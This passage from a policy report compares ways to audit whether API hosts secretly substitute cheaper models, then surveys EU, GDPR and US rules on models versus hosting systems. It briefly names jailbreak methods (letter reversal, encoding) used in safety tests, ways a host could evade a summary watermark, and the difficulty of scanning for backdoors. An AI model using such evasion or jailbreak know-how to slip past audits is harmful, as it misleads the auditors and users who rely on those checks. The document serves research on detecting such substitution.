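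| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The method detects models from other families easily, but detects the previous release of the same model less reliably. The second and third rows show the same substitute model on two different hosts, but the detection rate at *ρ* = 10% is 69% in the second row and zero in the third. The developer's default settings may produce text so predictable that few answers stand out. Doubling the number of answers didn't help in that case.

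With the same calibration and 200 answers, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected 10% substitution on short answers. The MMD test had only two answers per prompt in this comparison, whereas Gao and colleagues used an average of ten or more. It still detected no substitution in a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt.

The results depend on which setups the auditor considers legitimate. When the researchers left repetition and presence penalties out of the simulated setups, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 26.9% on short answers. The simulated setups also didn't cover one host that openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A flag therefore means the service differs from every simulated setup, which is a reason to question the host but doesn't prove fraud.

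The false-alarm rate also matters when cheating is rare. Suppose five of 100 hosts substitute 10% of requests, and an audit catches 69% of such hosts. With a false-alarm rate at the 10% limit, the audit would flag about 3.5 cheating hosts and 9.5 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. The highest false-alarm rate for long Qwen answers was 0.2%, and at that rate about 95% of the flags would be right. Each audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, so an auditor can repeat it before accusing anyone.

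### Checking reasoning summaries

Many services hide a model's full reasoning and show the user a short summary. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a system that puts a hidden statistical mark, or watermark, in that summary but not in the final answer. It requires the host's cooperation. Before the service starts, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model a set of words covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor also trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries.

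Later, the auditor needs only the advertised model's name, the summary and the key. If the summary contains *C* words from the model's set, its score is

*Z* = (*C* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. Suppose genuine summaries contain 90 such words on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with 62 scores −3.5, which suggests that another model wrote it.

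SUMMARK caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substituted summaries across mathematics, programming and general tasks, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. Ordinary text classifiers, which relied on differences in style rather than a watermark, averaged 25% to 87%. The main tests used four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger models behind commercial services.

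The system flagged at least 91% of summaries from 8-bit quantized copies of the three larger models, but only 4% of programming summaries from the quantized copy of the smallest. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut detection of substituted models to 79% on average and 57% for the worst pair. A host could also train a cheap model to imitate watermarked summaries, and for one pair the auditor accepted 63% of the imitations.

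Even a perfect check would verify only the summary, so a host could generate the answer with a cheap model and the summary with the genuine one. This is a serious gap for a safety assessment, because the answer is what helps or harms the user.

### Resellers that serve other models

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in every country, so unofficial resellers offer it, often at a discount. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited three in depth, testing eight models on each, for 24 endpoints in total. They identified the models with LLMmap, which sends selected questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Eleven of the endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised.

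In a controlled test, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so false alarms alone are very unlikely to explain 11 failures. The program is less reliable at identifying the substituted model. Two of the 11 endpoints matched a more expensive relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a reseller has no obvious reason to provide. Two services' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics contest. A model that small probably couldn't score that high. The services may have been running a model that the library didn't contain, or mixing several.

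The resellers also changed the results of safety tests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried jailbreaks on the models and had another model score the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Under an attack that reverses the letters of a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API but about 0.67 through each of the three resellers. Under an attack that encodes the request, GPT-5-mini scored 0.01 through OpenAI's API and 0.05 through one reseller on one set of requests. A researcher using the resellers would have underestimated the danger of the real Gemini model and overestimated that of the real GPT-5-mini.

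All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the model accessed through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. That could also explain the lower harmfulness score, since a model that reasons less may fail to decode a reversed request and therefore look safer without being more likely to refuse harmful requests.

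Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, studied ten commercial gateways that sell access to several developers' models. They trained classifiers on answers from the official APIs. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI as GPT-5's, but only 13% from one gateway and 35% from another. The rate for a third gateway was also 97%. If substitution caused the whole shortfall at the worst gateway, at least 87% of its answers came from another model, but the gateway's own instructions or settings could account for some of the shortfall.

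One gateway's "GPT-4o" also failed to recall facts from earlier in a conversation. After 24 turns, it passed the researchers' memory check in one of five conversations, while OpenAI's own service passed in all five. The gateway may have switched models or silently deleted part of the conversation. Either would matter for a safety test that depends on instructions given at the start.

### What an audit can establish about a closed model

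An outside auditor can't run API-TAIL or the rank test on Claude or GPT-6, because both tests need the model's weights. To check a reseller, the auditor can instead use the developer's official API as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) made this kind of comparison for 16 models, including several versions of Claude. With 250 requests per audit, the method distinguished honest service from complete substitution for all 240 combinations of advertised and substituted model. The average *p*-value for the hardest combination was about 0.005. Partial substitution would be harder to detect.

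An audit that compares a reseller's answers with the developer's can show that they differed during the test, but not whether the cause is different weights, lower precision or an added prompt. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because a close imitation could escape detection and the reseller could switch models the next day.

An auditor has no independent reference for the official API and can compare it only with its own earlier answers or with the same model on an authorised cloud. A safety institute could save a large sample of answers during its evaluation and repeat the prompts months later. If the answers had changed, the institute would know that its results might be out of date, but not whether the developer had changed the weights or the software around them. Unchanged answers would be some evidence that the service still behaved as it did during the evaluation,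 at least on those prompts. Identifying the weights would require the developer's cooperation, through attestation, a cryptographic proof or direct access for the auditor.

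## How law and procurement separate models from systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for the AI systems built on them. An outside auditor can't identify a closed model's weights without the developer's help, but the Act has allowed the European Commission to demand access since August 2, 2026. Several US laws and contract terms instead restrict a model because of who made it, and they differ on whether moving it to a US server affects the restriction.

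### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* adds the Commission's rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ computing operations to train it and it can generate language, images or video.

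An AI system, by contrast, is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. According to a recital to the Act, a model is not a system by itself and becomes one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. R1's downloaded files are therefore a model, and DeepSeek's chatbot is a system. An API is harder to classify because it comes with filters, routing and logs, yet the Act treats it as a way of putting a model on the market.

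Under the EU AI Act, model providers must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are excused from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duties of system providers depend on how the system is used. The provider of a program that screens job applicants must arrange risk management, logs and human oversight, while the provider of a chatbot mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

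A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Hosting someone else's model doesn't by itself make a company the provider. Microsoft offers R1 under DeepSeek's name, so DeepSeek probably remains the model provider, while Microsoft is responsible for any system it builds around the weights. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes over the model provider's duties.

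A company that modifies a model becomes a provider, under the Commission's guidelines, if

*C*(modification) / *C*(original) > 1/3

where *C* is the computing power used for training. Its duties then cover only the modification. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, as the Cursor executive estimated, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, nine times the threshold, so Cursor's maker would count as a model provider in Europe. Perplexity's retraining of R1 almost certainly falls far below it, although it removed most of the model's censorship. Quantization needs little or no training, yet some quantized builds refuse far less often than the original. The threshold is fairly easy to apply, but it measures how much work went into a change and not how much the change affects safety.

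The guidelines treat a developer's own changes more leniently. Models released before August 2, 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that a third party that significantly changes such a model after August 2, 2025 must follow the rules for the modified version. The original developer can argue that its later changes still belong to the old model, because the guidelines treat everything after the large pre-training run as one life cycle. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which have the same base, could legally be a single model despite their very different hacking scores. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that old test results apply to a new version just because the law treats both as the same model.

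### What the Commission can inspect

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, written for systemic-risk models, allows safeguards outside the weights. The possible measures it lists include input and output filters, access limited to vetted users, and training a model to refuse. The measures must withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. Z.ai therefore couldn't cite its request screening in a safety case for the GLM-5.3 download, although Anthropic could cite its classifiers in one for Fable.

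The Code also expects developers to give independent evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could then measure how often the closed US models answer harmful requests with their filters off, a figure missing from CAISI's safeguard comparison.

Under the Act, the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to let the experts ask for an unfiltered endpoint instead of the public API. A recall order couldn't reach private copies of an open model.

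National authorities supervise most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises a system only when the same company made both the system and its model, as with ChatGPT. If a European company builds a product on GLM-5.2, a national authority supervises the product and the AI Office supervises the weights. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, aimed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems and strengthen the AI Office's role where one company makes both the model and the system. It did not change the definitions of model and system.

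### Do weights contain personal data?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to information about identifiable people. Prompts and chat logs often contain such information, so a host has to comply with the law when it handles them. If the weights also contain personal information, anyone who stores a copy is processing personal data, including a company that runs R1 on its own server.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and leaves statistical relations between them, so the model holds no record of a person that someone could look up. It regarded attacks that extract training data as too laborious in practice to change this. On this view, people can demand access, correction or deletion for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model.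 The authority also thought that unlawful training would not by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model in a system.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected such a general answer in Opinion 28/2024 that December. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk of someone extracting that data from the model or obtaining it through prompts, deliberately or not. Authorities must decide this case by case, considering every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

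The same weights might therefore pass the Board's test when offered through an API and fail it when released for download. If each prompt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing somebody's data, an attacker has about a 0.1% chance of success with 1,000 prompts and about a 63% chance with a million. A host can block an account long before it sends a million prompts, but someone who has downloaded the model can keep trying and can also attack the weights directly.

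The Board's opinion also affects hosts that had no part in training the model. If the model still contains personal data, a company deploying it should appropriately assess whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. This would be hard with R1, whose training data remain unpublished.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, took a position between the two in its 2025 guidance. It asks developers to test whether attackers can extract personal data, and accepts that a system with strong enough protections may fall outside the GDPR even when the model inside it is covered. The host would then be providing the protections, and a user who took the weights elsewhere would no longer have those protections.

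Recent court rulings bear indirectly on whether model weights contain personal data, but none has decided the question. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for a party able to identify the people it describes, but not for one that can't. This suggests that the same weights could be personal data for one holder and not for another, although the case didn't involve AI. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a model's parameters contained copies of song lyrics it could reproduce from simple prompts. The case concerned copyright, but it weakens Hamburg's argument that statistical relations between tokens can't hold particular content. The same month, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy because they stored no images.

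### US texts that name foreign models

Congress defined the DeepSeek problem in two different ways in its defence authorization act for 2026. One definition is in Section 1532, which requires the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from Defense Department systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. According to the copy in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the term includes "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", as well as AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, or from companies High Flyer owns, funds or supports. The section applies wherever the model is hosted, so R1 on a contractor's own server in Virginia is covered if the contractor uses it for a defence contract, but not if it uses R1 only for other customers. The Secretary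 can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing.

Section 1532 only requires the Secretary to consider guidance against AI from other Chinese developers and from developers in Russia, Iran and North Korea. Contractors must follow that guidance if the Secretary issues it. Without it, the section doesn't prohibit GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* instead describes a ban that extends to systems from all four countries.

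Altered models are harder to classify. The definition covers the version of R1 distilled into Llama 70B because DeepSeek itself released it. Perplexity developed R1-1776 by retraining DeepSeek's weights, but a cautious contractor would assume that it still contains AI developed by DeepSeek. The law firm Freshfields advises that applying the definition requires investigating a model's origins and ownership, which is difficult when a supplier hides the base model.

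Section 6604 covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems and has a much narrower target, "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" (AGORA's copy, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). R1 on Microsoft's Azure is neither DeepSeek's application nor, on an ordinary reading, its successor. Section 1532 forbids the National Security Agency from running the weights because the agency belongs to the Defense Department. The CIA is outside the department, and neither section clearly stops it from running them, though its own security rules might.

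The *No Adversarial AI Act*, which U.S. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters proposed in 2025, uses different tests for listing AI and for removing it. A federal council would list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary". Agencies would then consider removing AI "provided by a covered foreign adversary entity included on the list". DeepSeek developed R1, but Microsoft provides it on Azure, so an agency could argue that the removal provision doesn't apply there. That argument would be weaker for a copy downloaded from DeepSeek's own page.

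Another drafting problem is that the bill defines "foreign adversary" as a country and uses a separate term, "foreign adversary entity", for companies based there. Read literally, the list would contain only AI that a government itself had developed, which can't be what the senators meant. ExecutiveGov describes it as a list of AI from companies associated with the four adversary countries and calls the result a ban, but the bill only requires agencies to "review and consider" removal. Digital Policy Alert (2025) lists the House version, introduced on June 25, 2025, as under deliberation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

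The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, changed its approach twice in 2026. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed contractors to use only systems "developed and produced in the United States" and prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The draft would have banned DeepSeek's weights on any server. It would also have banned Composer 2, which has a Chinese base model, and the models of the French company Mistral.

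The June draft replaced the prohibition with a preference. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that contractors would have had to "maximize" the use of models "developed, managed, and operated" by US companies free of foreign control. R1 on Azure fails the development condition but may meet the other two. The draft also separated the companies behind a service into four roles: the model's developer, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that sets its system prompt and guardrails, and the provider that delivers the finished product. These roles roughly match the layers a safety assessor has to separate.

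Each role had its own duties, which the main contractor had to pass on. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that these duties would apply to developers who might not be party to the contract. An open-weight developer such as Z.ai may not know that a contractor has downloaded its model.

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and drops the four roles. Contractors now pass duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause defines an open-weight model as one whose "model parameters are publicly available, but corresponding training code and data are not", according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors need not pass down the terms on foreign origin and control for fully open models, whose training code and data are also public. Will (2026) reports in *GSA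 issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that open-weight models don't get the same exception. Running GLM-5.2 on a US server therefore doesn't free it from those terms, although the lack of an exception doesn't by itself ban the model.

The final clause also covers changes in the service. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that substantially weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate. A host that removed a filter would have to report it even if the weights stayed the same.

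The table shows how each text applies to R1 on a US company's server and, for contrast, to OpenAI's gpt-oss on a Chinese company's server in Beijing.

| Text | R1 on a US server | gpt-oss on a server in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 6604 | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| No Adversarial AI Act (proposed) | Probably listed, but removal is doubtful | Not listed |
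| GSA, March draft | Prohibited | Probably prohibited, as foreign-controlled |
| GSA, June draft | Disfavoured because of its developer | Disfavoured because of its operator |
| GSA, final clause | Foreign-control terms apply | Host is bound if it handles government data |

### Should rules follow the developer or the host?

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for looking at the developer. Chinese rules require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values", and developers must pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. Remler argues that the resulting ideology and security flaws enter foreign infrastructure with the models, even if Beijing does nothing further. The tests of DeepSeek's models on other hosts partly support him, since both the censorship and the weak resistance to hijacking persisted.

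However, a developer's country is only a rough guide to such flaws. Remler cites CAISI's hijacking results for DeepSeek, but GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, withstood every publicly known attack that CAISI later tried on it. If tests can find a fault, a buyer learns more by testing the model than by knowing where its developer is based.

Backdoors are a better argument for developer-based rules. Scanners can't yet rule out backdoors in a model as large as R1, so a military has reason to consider who trained it and which government could pressure that company. The argument is weaker for a system that summarises public documents and has no tools, because a backdoor could do less damage.

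Remler also warns that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives China leverage over the users who come to depend on them. If users have downloaded the weights, this leverage is limited to future versions. Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting open models. A company that relies on them should therefore keep an alternative ready, but it needn't delete a model that works.

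Host-based rules suit risks that come from handling data. ExecutiveGov reports that the No Adversarial AI Act responded to reports of DeepSeek and other companies storing US users' data in China. Running the weights in the United States solves that problem, yet the bill would still list the model. Conversely, Section 1532 is based only on the developer, so it wouldn't stop an office from sending prompts to gpt-oss hosted in Beijing, though other security rules might.

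Companies' views on this tend to match what they sell. Nvidia, which profits when anyone runs a model on its chips, told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". BSA, a software industry group, wanted the June draft limited mostly to model developers, which would have spared many of the companies that build services on those developers' models. It also asked GSA to drop the restrictions on foreign open-source components. In the final clause, GSA moved partway towards Nvidia's position but kept the origin terms for open-weight models.

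Buyers can set rules for both the model and the service that hosts it. Remler recommends that the Commerce Department set security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers, and Meinhardt and colleagues want policy based on how people deploy the models. A US agency considering GLM-5.2 could test the weights for hijacking and political slant, then set separate terms for the host on logs, filters and server location.
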